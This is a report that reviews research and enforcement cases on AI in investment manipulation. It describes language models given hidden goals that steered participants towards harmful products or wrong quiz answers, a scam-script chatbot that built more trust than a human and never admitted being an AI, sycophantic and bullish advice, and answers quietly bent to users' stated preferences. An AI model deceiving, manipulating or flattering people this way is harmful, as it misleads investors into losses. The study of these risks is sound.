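The bonus was the only money people could lose in the experiment, but their willingness to stake it is a poor measure of whether they followed the AI's advice, because they staked it on their own final split either way. The AI groups may have staked the dollar more often because a conversation left them feeling better informed.

Staking the dollar was also a good bet, given the figures participants saw. The replay was supposed to double the dollar if the portfolio grew by more than 5%, halve it if the portfolio fell by more than 5%, and return it otherwise. Participants who put everything in the stable fund could not lose any of their stake, because a good year (up 8%) would double it and a bad year (down 2%) would return it. With everything in the risky fund and an even chance of a good or bad year, the stake would be worth $1.25 on average.

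The results also combine people the AI pushed towards the risky fund with people it pushed towards the stable one. Steering someone away from a fund that could lose a quarter of its value in a year may help them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model with a hidden goal can influence investment choices, but not that this influence costs people money.

### India, Britain and the United States

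Indian participants differed sharply from British and American ones in how often they strengthened a preference, staked the bonus or asked for an adviser. Rates of switching funds were more alike across the countries, and only the gap between India and the United States was significant. British and American participants differed significantly only in how often they staked the bonus.

These comparisons combine the AI groups with the card group, so they show that Indian participants behaved differently in the experiment as a whole, but not whether the AI influenced them more or less. Indian participants also chose between funds with higher advertised returns and had a different extra bonus, 60 rupees. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, so the overall percentages may not hold elsewhere.

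### When one choice is clearly worse

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured harmful influence more directly by giving 233 participants choices with a right answer. The participants faced either emotional dilemmas or decisions labelled "financial", which involved shopping rather than investing. In the financial decisions, participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a clothing website for an imaginary customer with a stated budget.

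Each choice had four options, and only one suited the customer. Another looked like a scam, with an unusually low price, few reviews and sales by pre-order only. Of the other two, one cost more than the budget and one was cheap at first but had recurring fees.

Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group talked to a helpful version of the model. A second talked to a manipulative version, which was told it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the right one. A third talked to a version with the same incentives and a list of psychological tactics.

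In the shopping decisions, people moved towards a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative version, 60% with the manipulative version that also had the list, and 28% with the helpful version. The study's abstract gives 36% for the helpful version, but the gap is more than 20 percentage points either way. These figures include moves from one harmful option to another, which helps explain why the figure is so high even for a helpful assistant. People moved towards the right option in 4–5% of cases with the two manipulative versions, compared with 32% with the helpful version.

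The list of tactics therefore added little, as did the instruction to manipulate in the fund experiment. A promoter may be able to get these results without knowing any psychology, by giving a model a goal and hiding that goal from the customer.

The version with the list also rarely made up information. It did so in 3.9% of its shopping replies and used urgency in 3.0%, but it appealed to pleasure in 30% and diverted attention in 23%. Some of the replies that appealed to pleasure or diverted attention may also have contained false claims, but a filter for invented facts or "buy now" pressure would probably have missed most of the persuasion.

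Among people who made shopping decisions, 87% of those who talked to the manipulative version called it helpful, as did 79% of those who talked to the version with the list. Unprompted, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But nobody was spending their own money, and people may give in more easily when an imaginary customer will pay.

### Can an AI out-persuade a paid human?

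Neither of these experiments compared the AI with a human persuader. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did, using a quiz in which 888 people earned money for correct answers. Of these, 180 took the quiz alone. The others discussed each question in a live chat, half with a human who earned money for persuading them and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was secretly told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

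| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone answered 70% correctly. Misleading advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as misleading advice from a human did. Because pay depended on correct answers, bad advice also reduced what people could earn. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but many still followed the misleading advice and answered incorrectly.

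Most of the questions tested general knowledge, such as the name of Charles Darwin's ship, though a few asked whether the S&P 500 or Tesla's share price would rise. A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 included six finance questions, such as whether gold had outperformed the S&P 500 over the past century. Across all its questions, misleading advice from DeepSeek reduced accuracy from 75% to 58%. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so it is weaker evidence about whether AI or people persuade better.

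The human persuaders were online workers, not professional salespeople, so they were easier for Claude to outperform than a practised phone fraudster would be. They also made much less effort, writing an average of 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage was also linked to its frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely".

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about a point with each question, mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of those arguments, they followed Claude's advice 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise, but they did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way.

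This suggests that people learn to distrust an AI once they catch it being wrong, but an error about a share price is much harder to catch than one about Darwin's ship. The victim of a pump-and-dump may not discover the error until the price collapses. In an investment-club scam, the first tips may even do well.

### A week of messages

Romance-investment fraud depends on trust that builds over weeks. A fraudster starts a friendship or romance by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an AI could build that trust.

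The study's 22 participants, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a program that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program delayed its replies, added typos and split long messages into short bursts. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic.

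At the end of the week, participants answered questions about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The AI scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). If both partners asked all 22 people, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, so some people may have found the AI's app more useful.

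Participants may have trusted the AI more because it was more available. They sent it 70–80% of their messages, and several praised how attentively it listened. The human partners chatted as part of their normal work and had little to gain from success. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and may be under threat of violence, so they could be more persuasive than the human partners in the study.

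Few participants seriously doubted during the week that the AI was human. In a separate test, the researchers gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model, in several ways, whether it was an AI. In 300 attempts, no model said that it was.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, everyone reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Nobody described a fully automated relationship, and senior staff still handled the stage when victims sent money.

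Cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The earlier argument that AI makes long conversations much cheaper for fraudsters therefore applies to promoters who pay ordinary wages, but compounds that pay their workers almost nothing may not save any money. That could change if AI prices fall.

### How much would carry over to real investments?

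In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind cautions that people's behaviour in its controlled fund experiment does not necessarily predict their behaviour in the real world.

The small stakes are one reason. Someone who is about to invest $20,000 will probably think longer than someone with a $1 bonus, and may ask a relative first. The difference is smaller for speculative purchases. Investors in the German pump-and-dump study lost only about 1% of their accounts on average, and people may not think hard about a small bet.

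The funds were also fictional, so participants knew only what the researchers told them. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade someone to sell Apple shares, which most investors already have an opinion about. An obscure mining company or a week-old memecoin is a closer match, since buyers may have little information besides the promotion.

Real investors can also look for a second opinion. In the quiz experiment, participants could be excluded for searching the web, and in the fund experiment, they could not look up an invented fund. A search might turn up a regulator's warning and undo the effect of a conversation, but in an investment-club scam, the second opinion may come from the group's fake members.

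The fund, shopping and quiz experiments measured people's choices straight after the conversations, so they can't show how long the effects lasted. This limitation matters much less for a cryptocurrency pump, in which the price may peak within two minutes, than for retirement savings, which people can reconsider for years.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Donations depend on personal values in a way that a choice between two funds may not. The advice may also have changed individual decisions in opposite directions, leaving the averages the same.

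## Is AI investment advice slanted, and do people follow it?

An AI assistant can give one-sided investment advice even if nobody has given it a hidden goal. It may be sycophantic, or bullish whatever the user thinks. It may also have a product bias, recommending the same few stocks, funds or coins to people in very different situations. Investors can partly protect themselves from sycophancy by keeping their opinion out of the question, but that doesn't reduce bullishness or product bias.

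### Are AI replies more bullish than human ones?

Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, compared how people and a language model reply to the same stock tips. They collected WallStreetBets posts from 2013 to 2022 that argued for or against a particular stock, and had the model reply to each one as if it were taking part in the discussion. The main comparison covers the 15,206 posts that had at least one direct reply from a person.

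To measure tone, the researchers showed a post to a language model, asked whether the stock was more likely to rise or fall in the short run, and recorded the probability it gave to a rise. Then they added a reply to the post and asked again. If the probability goes from 60% to 70%, the reply has shifted the conversation's tone by +0.10.

On average, the AI replies shifted the conversation by +0.03 and the human replies by −0.23, a gap of 0.26. The gap arose mostly because other forum users argued against the optimism of the typical post, while the AI left it roughly unchanged. The main effect of taking an investment idea to a chatbot instead of a forum may therefore be that the investor hears less criticism.

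The figure for human replies depends heavily on which model scores the texts. In the main analysis, the same model wrote the AI replies and scored everything. When Balasubramaniam and colleagues scored the texts with an earlier version of that model, not yet trained as an assistant, human replies also made the conversation more bullish, by 0.065. The AI replies were still more bullish, but the gap was only 0.11. WallStreetBets users are fond of sarcasm, which a small model could easily misread.

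The AI's replies to bearish posts were more bullish than people's replies, by 0.13 with the main scoring model and 0.10 with the alternative. If the AI had simply agreed with users more than people did, its replies to these posts should have been more bearish. But 0.13 is half the overall gap of 0.26, so by the main measure the AI differed from people most when the user was already optimistic, which would fit a mixture of bullish bias and sycophancy. With the alternative scoring, the gap was nearly as large on bearish posts as on bullish ones, which suggests that sycophancy played a smaller part.

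Starting the instructions with "You are a professional investor" reduced the gap by 14% with the main scoring model and 27% with the alternative. Adding that sentence to an investor's question therefore probably won't remove much of the slant.

### Does assistant training cause the bullishness?

To find the source of the slant, Balasubramaniam and colleagues also generated replies with the version of the model that had only been pretrained. Both versions had the same pretraining data, so any difference between their replies should come from the later training that turned one into an assistant, or from the chat format that goes with it.

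The assistant was more bullish than the pretrained version under both scoring methods. With the main scoring model, the pretrained version was 0.22 more bullish than human replies and the assistant was 0.27 more bullish. With the alternative, the gaps were 0.02 and 0.11. Assistant training may therefore account for less than a fifth of the assistant's extra bullishness or about four-fifths of it, depending on the scoring method. The assistant also used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" three times as often.

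The model in these tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is a small model from 2023 and far less capable than the assistants investors use now. Balasubramaniam and colleagues repeated the main test on 2,000 posts with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found a larger gap of 0.42, including 0.17 on bearish posts. But GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and it scored its own replies. The instructions were also to write a forum comment rather than give advice. Someone who asks a current assistant whether to buy a stock may get warnings that a forum comment would leave out.

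A bullish reply can still be right. Stocks with higher scores after the AI reply did somewhat better over the next one to five days, which suggests the replies preserved some of the information in the posts. However, about 83% of the posts were matched to same-day returns, so people may have written many of them because the price was already moving. Posts matched to later returns showed no clear link between scores and returns.

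### How a bullish default and agreement can combine

Balasubramaniam and colleagues use a simple model to show how an assistant could make both bearish and bullish conversations more bullish. It has three ingredients:

- The default, p, is the probability of a price rise that the assistant would assume before taking account of the user's argument.
- Responsiveness, t, is the weight the assistant gives to the user's view, from 0 to 1.
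- Decisiveness, g, is the assistant's tendency to avoid hedged answers near 50%.

If r is the probability of a rise that the user's post implies, the assistant first forms a blended view:

v = (1 − t)p + t·r

It then states a more emphatic version of that view:

reply = 0.5 + (v − 0.5)/(1 − g)

Suppose the assistant's default estimate of the chance of a rise is 70%, it gives equal weight to that default and the user's view, and g is 0.2. If a bearish user puts the chance at 40%, the blended view is 55%. Decisiveness increases its distance from 50% by a quarter, so the reply implies about 56%. If a bullish user puts the chance at 80%, the blended view is 75% and the reply implies about 81%.

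The table compares this assistant with three others. All the numbers are invented.

| Assistant | Reply to a user at 40% | Reply to a user at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's view, not decisive | 40% | 80% |
| Adopts the user's view, decisive | 38% | 88% |
| Bullish default, not decisive | 55% | 75% |
| Bullish default, decisive | 56% | 81% |

Only the last assistant is more bullish than both users. An assistant that agreed completely would only match each user's view, and one that always gave its 70% default would be less bullish than the bullish user. In this model, telling an assistant to be less agreeable might backfire, because giving less weight to the bearish user's view would move its reply closer to its own bullish default.

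This organises the results but does not describe what happens inside a language model. A much higher default, such as 90%, would also make the assistant more bullish than both users, even with no decisiveness.

### Can a user's preferences change the facts an assistant reports?

An assistant that gets the facts wrong can mislead an investor without recommending anything. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users' opinions made eight models less accurate on financial questions with known answers. One test, FinanceBench, supplies the relevant material with the question. The other, Finance Agent, requires the model to use tools to find information in company filings and then do calculations.

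The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, put pressure on the models in several ways. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer and told it to try again, sometimes also proposing a wrong answer. In others, the model received a description of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on FinanceBench for five of the models.

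| Model | No pressure | User proposes a wrong answer | Preferences favour a wrong answer | Same preferences, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 76% | 27% | 60% |

Background information about the user reduced all five models' accuracy more than an open challenge did. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not fall when the user proposed a wrong answer, but it fell by 38 percentage points when the user's preferences favoured one. Adding neutral text left every model's accuracy at 80% or higher, so the extra text alone did not cause the drops.

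An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have a record of how much an investor likes a company, even if the investor doesn't realize it. Asking a neutral question about the company's debts would then give the investor less protection against a slanted answer.

The models often gave no sign of the influence. When the preferences were part of the question, 52% to 85% of wrong answers on FinanceBench, depending on the model, did not acknowledge them. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, but a user would have had little chance of noticing the influence on the rest.

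Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the test harsh by writing preferences that contradicted the correct answer to each question. Real users' preferences will often be irrelevant to the answer or consistent with it. Some models may also have treated a preference as an instruction. If a user always calculates a ratio in an unusual way, an assistant could reasonably do the same, provided it says so.

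Results on Finance Agent were more varied. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as accurate with the preferences in the question (66%) as without them (65%), but its accuracy fell to 54% when it received them through a simulated memory tool. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 67% without the preferences to 52% with them in the question and 60% with the memory tool.

The most effective remedy was to have a second model filter out biased information before the first model saw it. As the table shows, this recovered much of the lost accuracy on FinanceBench but never all of it. The filter helped Kimi K2 Thinking much less on Finance Agent, where preferences lowered its accuracy from 50% to 12% and the filter raised it only to 20%.

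Labelling information with a reliability score helped some model families moderately. Training a model on examples that contained misleading preferences did not make it robust to new misleading preferences. A company that runs an investment assistant could therefore reduce the problem by controlling the information its model receives, but users of a general chatbot can't easily do this themselves.

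### Do assistants have favourite products?

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products and mixed portfolios. Their 16,200 requests varied the budget, investment length, user's risk tolerance, market conditions and preferred product type. Each model received every request five times, for a total of 567,000 requests.

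The models repeatedly named a small number of products, with Apple and Microsoft consistently among the most common stocks. The number of different stocks they named ranged from 278 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2,961 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For mutual funds, the models named an average of only 47 different products each, and Gemini 1.5 Flash named 12.

Zhi and colleagues summarise this concentration with the Gini index, which economists also use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a model recommends every product it names equally often, and it approaches 1 if a few products get nearly all the recommendations. With n products in order from least to most recommended, and xᵢ as the number of recommendations for product i, the index is:

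G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n·Σxᵢ)

They also calculated it from the amounts of money the models suggested investing, which gave an average of about 0.93 across all the models and 0.95 for stocks. Instructions designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

Good advice can also produce a high Gini index. The index is lowest when an adviser recommends every investment equally often, but a sensible adviser would recommend a global index fund far more often than an obscure mining company. Apple and Microsoft are also among the largest companies in the world, so a fund that weights companies by size would hold a lot of both.

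The index can even rise when advice becomes more varied. If a model recommends Apple 97 times and three other stocks once each, the index is 0.72. If it also recommends six more stocks once each, the index rises to 0.82. The high scores may therefore come partly from long lists of stocks that a model mentioned only once or twice.

The differences between models are harder to explain as good judgement. Each model tended to recommend different investments, so two people with identical finances could end up with different portfolios because they used different chatbots. If millions of people use the same chatbot, the investments it recommends most could also attract a lot of money for reasons that have little to do with the companies.

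A preference for giant companies would steer investors away from the tiny stocks that pump-and-dump groups usually choose. The more likely harm is that investors end up with an undiversified portfolio, or with a fund that charges higher fees than a similar one the model rarely mentions. The study found these preferences without any sign that a company had paid for them, so they are a separate problem from paid placement.

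The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and developers have since released several newer generations. The prompts also required the models to list products without explanation, so they couldn't first ask about someone's debts or existing investments, as a current assistant might.

### Does sycophantic advice change decisions?

A slanted answer harms an investor only if it changes what the investor does. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from investing and saving to sharing money with a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning.

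Participants then made some decisions without advice. For the others, they first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and their opening message usually mentioned which way they were leaning. The assistant had ordinary instructions in every chat, and in half of them it was also instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

If sycophancy makes people more extreme, a chat should widen the gap between people with opposite leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's decisions normally vary. The gap was about 1.03 without a chat, and the table shows how the chats changed it.

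| Measure | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the assistant's arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, all 30 decisions | −0.22 | −0.03 (no clear change) |
| Change in the gap, five financial decisions | −0.15 (weak evidence) | −0.12 (no clear change) |
| Change in the gap in confidence, all decisions | −0.07 (weak evidence) | +0.12 |

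The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, but it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Even when 62% of its arguments support the user, the other 38% may include something the user hadn't considered. People who had an ordinary chat also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer.

Few researchers expected this result. Of 249 experts surveyed about the experiment, 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant's advice would push people apart.

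The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high because three of the decisions had only two options, and random changes of mind on those tend to make the groups more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's confidence in them, the overall reduction was about 0.14, close to the figure for financial decisions.

The more sycophantic assistant had no clear effect on the gap in decisions, but it made people more confident in their initial leaning. Even if their decisions don't change, more confident investors may be slower to sell when the price falls, although the experiment didn't follow participants long enough to test this.

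### What happened in the investment tasks?

Two of the five financial decisions were about investing. In the first, participants divided $1,000 for a year between a savings account with a guaranteed 2% return and a stock fund that had historically returned about 5%. In the second, they predicted the value after three years of $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The other three were about saving, leasing a car and estimating a tax bill.

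One participant who leaned towards savings told the ordinary assistant that a 15% fall in the fund would be upsetting. The assistant suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 in the fund. Another participant, who leaned towards the fund, talked to the more sycophantic assistant, which still mentioned that an equal split might bring peace of mind. That participant put $650 in the fund.

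Only one of the 30 decisions, about the price of coffee, showed even weak evidence that the ordinary assistant pushed people apart. The investment tasks therefore show no sign that sycophancy made people more extreme. But the evidence for each task is imprecise, because only about a third of the participants faced each one.

The financial results also weakly suggest that the assistant was not strongly bullish. People who had leaned towards the higher option, such as investing more in the fund or predicting larger gains, chose lower amounts after an ordinary chat, by 0.17 standard deviations. People who had leaned towards the lower option barely changed. A strongly bullish assistant should have raised the amounts in the investment tasks. But this result combines all five financial decisions, so it could come mainly from the car lease or the tax bill.

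The stakes were also small. If the researchers selected a participant's portfolio for payment, the participant received 1/350 of its value a year later, or about $3. Participants earned nothing for their stock market predictions. No participant was defending an investment that had already lost them thousands of dollars, which is when investors may most want to hear that they were right.

### Do people want more flattery?

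If investors preferred flattering assistants, competition could make sycophancy worse. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of such a preference in their experiment. Participants didn't know which instructions their assistant had, but they rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want that assistant again, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

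These differences are small, and they don't show that people dislike flattery. The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, so its developers may have settled on roughly the amount users like. Three minutes is also a short time to become attached to an assistant that always agrees.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models, including ones released in 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no clear trend since 2024. Sycophancy is therefore the best documented of the three slants in recent models, but the test covered only first replies, so it would not detect an assistant that gives in after the user argues for ten minutes.

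### Why expected flattery may do little harm

Conlon and Schwardmann use a model to suggest that users learn to discount AI advice, much as people learn to discount praise from a friend who they know praises everything.

Suppose Anna leans towards putting $700 of her $1,000 in a stock fund, and Ben leans towards $300. Without sycophancy, the assistant would recommend $500 to both. Instead, it shifts its advice $100 towards each user's leaning, recommending $600 to Anna and $400 to Ben. If both expect this shift, they can work out that the original recommendation was $500. If they then give that figure and their own equal weight, Anna invests $600 and Ben invests $400, which reduces the gap between them from $400 to $200.

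In general, the change in the gap is:

w × [2(s − e) − D]

Here D is the gap before any advice, w is the weight users give the advice, s is the size of the sycophantic shift, and e is the shift users expect. If s and e are equal, the amount of flattery makes no difference. The table applies the formula to Anna and Ben.

| Actual shift | Expected shift | Anna invests | Ben invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
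| No advice | No advice | $700 | $300 | $400 |
| $100 | $100 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| $100 | $0 | $650 | $350 | $300 |
| $300 | $100 | $700 | $300 | $400 |
| $300 | $0 | $750 | $250 | $500 |

The fourth row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic assistant, which flattered people more than they were used to, and the benefit of its advice disappeared. In the last row, unsuspecting users become more extreme, which is the outcome that worries critics of sycophancy.

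The evidence that people discount flattery is indirect, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much flattery they expected. An ordinary chat reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among those who used it less often. This fits the idea that experience teaches people to expect flattery. But the frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may simply have given the advice more weight.

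### When discounting fails

The argument assumes that the assistant's assessment would be useful without the flattery. The assistant can draw on accounts, news and analysts' reports for a large company, but much of the available text about a tiny company or a new memecoin may come from promoters. An investor who correctly discounts the flattery could still be left with the promoters' opinion.

Users also need to know which way the advice leans. Someone who expects sycophancy will correct for a shift towards their own view, but that won't remove a bullish bias. Suppose a biased assistant treats $600 as the right amount for both Anna and Ben, when an unbiased view would be $500. They correct for the flattery they expect and arrive at $600. Anna then invests $650 and Ben $450.

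The gap between them is still $200, the same as without the bias, but each has invested $50 more. Measuring the gap between opposite-leaning people can't reveal a bias that affects everyone equally, or a product bias that leads both of them to the same expensive fund. To find such effects, researchers would have to compare people's average choices with and without the assistant, and then judge which choices were better.

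People may also fail to discount slanted advice when an assistant remembers their preferences. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, most of the wrong answers contained no sign that those preferences had influenced them. People can learn to discount praise like "great idea!" much more easily than a wrong figure for a company's debt.

### Do people follow an AI as readily as a human adviser?

The Ontario Securities Commission tested whether people respond differently to a suggestion depending on who appears to have made it. In an online experiment, Canadian adults divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash. The suggested split came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human adviser using an AI tool, depending on the group. Only some of the suggestions were sound.

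People followed advice most closely when it came from a human using an AI tool. Their choices were 9% closer to the suggestion than those of people advised by a human alone, and 6% closer than with an AI alone. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

The commission found no material difference between the AI and the human adviser, and concludes that Canadians trust AI suggestions. That goes a little further than the result supports, since people could have treated the two alike by largely ignoring both. A close match between someone's choice and a suggestion is also poor evidence of influence if they would have chosen something similar anyway.

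In the first round of the experiment, the unsound suggestion put 20% of the money in cash, which the researchers considered far too much. Participants tended to hold about that much cash whichever suggestion they received, so they appeared to follow the unsound advice more closely than the sound advice. About three months later, the researchers ran a second round in which both suggestions had the same share of cash, and they added a group that received no suggestion.

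The comparison with a human using AI matters especially for Canadian investors, because Canadian rules require human oversight of AI recommendations. If people do follow advice from a human using AI more closely, human involvement would make good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful, unless the human catches the AI's mistakes.

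## What do enforcement cases show about AI in investment fraud?

In recent American fraud cases that mention AI, the SEC mainly describes AI as something the fraudsters advertised. Chinese authorities have punished people who used AI to write false market rumours, but those people earned little or nothing. Investors have lost far more to stock pumps run through chat groups, but those cases provide little evidence about AI's role.

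### Two advisers that exaggerated their AI

The SEC's early AI-washing cases involved operating businesses. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia, which paid a $225,000 penalty, and Global Predictions, which paid $175,000. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' own data to pick investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

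Customers of firms like these get a real service, but it differs from the one advertised. In the SEC's later cases, there was no service, and investors lost most or all of what they sent.

### From an advertisement to a blocked withdrawal

In December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed cryptocurrency platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, along with four investment clubs that sent people to them. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that American retail investors lost at least $14 million between January 2024 and January 2025. The defendants are all companies, and the SEC's account consists of allegations.

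One of the clubs, AI Wealth, sent its members to Morocoin. People reached the clubs through social media advertisements, some with deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. The advertisements led to a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" commented on the economy and an "assistant" chatted with members day to day. Both sent trading tips, or "signals", that they said came from AI. Some members posted screenshots of winning trades, and the SEC believes that at least some of these came from people working for the scheme.

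The professor and assistant then told members to open accounts with Morocoin. Investors paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, or gave cash to a courier. The website showed live prices and account balances like a real exchange, but no trading took place.

In May 2024 the club began to promote a new token from NeuralNet, a fictitious company said to be developing brain-computer interfaces. One investor bought the token at $2 and saw the price on the screen rise above $16. The club then promoted a token from SatCommTech, a fictitious satellite company. The professor said his AI program valued SatCommTech at $20 billion, and he promised investors at least 20 times their money.

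The assistant told one investor to put at least $1 million into the second token. To invest enough, the investor borrowed about $215,000 from Morocoin in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Neither the loan nor the token was real, and Morocoin only changed the numbers on the screen. The investor's balance then appeared to grow to about $28 million.

When investors tried to withdraw, Morocoin told them to first repay their fictitious loans with money from outside their accounts. Paying $215,000 can look like an easy decision to someone who believes they have $28 million, because it is less than 1% of the balance.

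In June 2024 Morocoin said that the SEC and another regulator were investigating it and would freeze all accounts for about three years. Investors had ten days to withdraw their money and could pay an extra fee to speed up withdrawals. Some paid, but nobody got any money out, and the platforms eventually cut off investors' access.

The table shows the losses the SEC had traced when it filed the case.

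| Platform | Clubs that sent investors there | Lost in cryptocurrency | Lost in ordinary money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin | AI Wealth, Lane Wealth | $5.5 million | $4.1 million | $9.6 million |
| Cirkor | Zenith | $1.6 million | $2.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Berge | AI Investment Education Foundation | $0.3 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |

The SEC counted 57 investors who lost cryptocurrency and 26 who lost ordinary money. Some people may be in both groups, so the average loss was between $169,000 and $246,000. In the German pump-and-dump study, the average was €770. A stock pump ends when the price collapses, whereas the operators of a fake platform can keep asking the same person for more money. But people who lose large sums are also more likely to come forward, so the SEC's average may be too high.

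### How much of the Morocoin scheme was really AI?

The SEC alleges only one use of AI, the deepfake videos. It says the claim that the signals came from AI was false and that the defendants misrepresented the existence of the signal software. AI was also part of the sales pitch. Two of the clubs had "AI" in their names, NeuralNet was supposed to combine AI with neuroscience, and a third fictitious company was supposed to build humanoid robots.

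News coverage can blur this difference. According to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*, the companies filled the chats with AI-generated investment tips. The SEC alleges nearly the opposite, and its announcement (2025) calls the tips "supposedly AI-generated". A count of AI frauds based on news reports would probably misclassify this case.

The SEC doesn't say who or what wrote the WhatsApp messages, so a language model could still have written some of them. In one message the SEC quotes, the professor told members that brain-computer interfaces were "officially able to unrestrictedly help humans successfully recover from complex diseases". A good language model asked for persuasive English probably wouldn't write that. It reads more like a rough translation, and the SEC traced some of the money to accounts held by Chinese or Burmese people in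 Southeast Asia. But one clumsy message is weak evidence about the thousands that the clubs must have sent.

The deepfakes may have mattered a great deal, since victims joined the clubs through advertisements. But the SEC doesn't estimate how many victims saw a deepfake, so there is no way to attribute any part of the $14 million to the deepfakes.

A trial could have produced better evidence, but defendants like these rarely appear in court. The SEC had already sued AI Investment Education Foundation separately over false statements in a regulatory filing, and a court entered a default judgment against it in April 2026, according to the SEC (2026). Courts issue default judgments when a defendant fails to respond, so the evidence isn't tested as it would be at trial.

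### Trading bots that never traded

On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued the operators of two more platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Together the two schemes took at least $15.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026).

Cryptoaiml accounts for most of that, with about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors between August 2024 and March 2025. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026), an article in the trade publication InvestmentNews, describes how it allegedly worked. The fraudsters ran a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community", in which someone posed as the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details from the firm's website. They claimed their AI signals were 98% accurate and that Citadel would cover up to 90% of members' trading risk.

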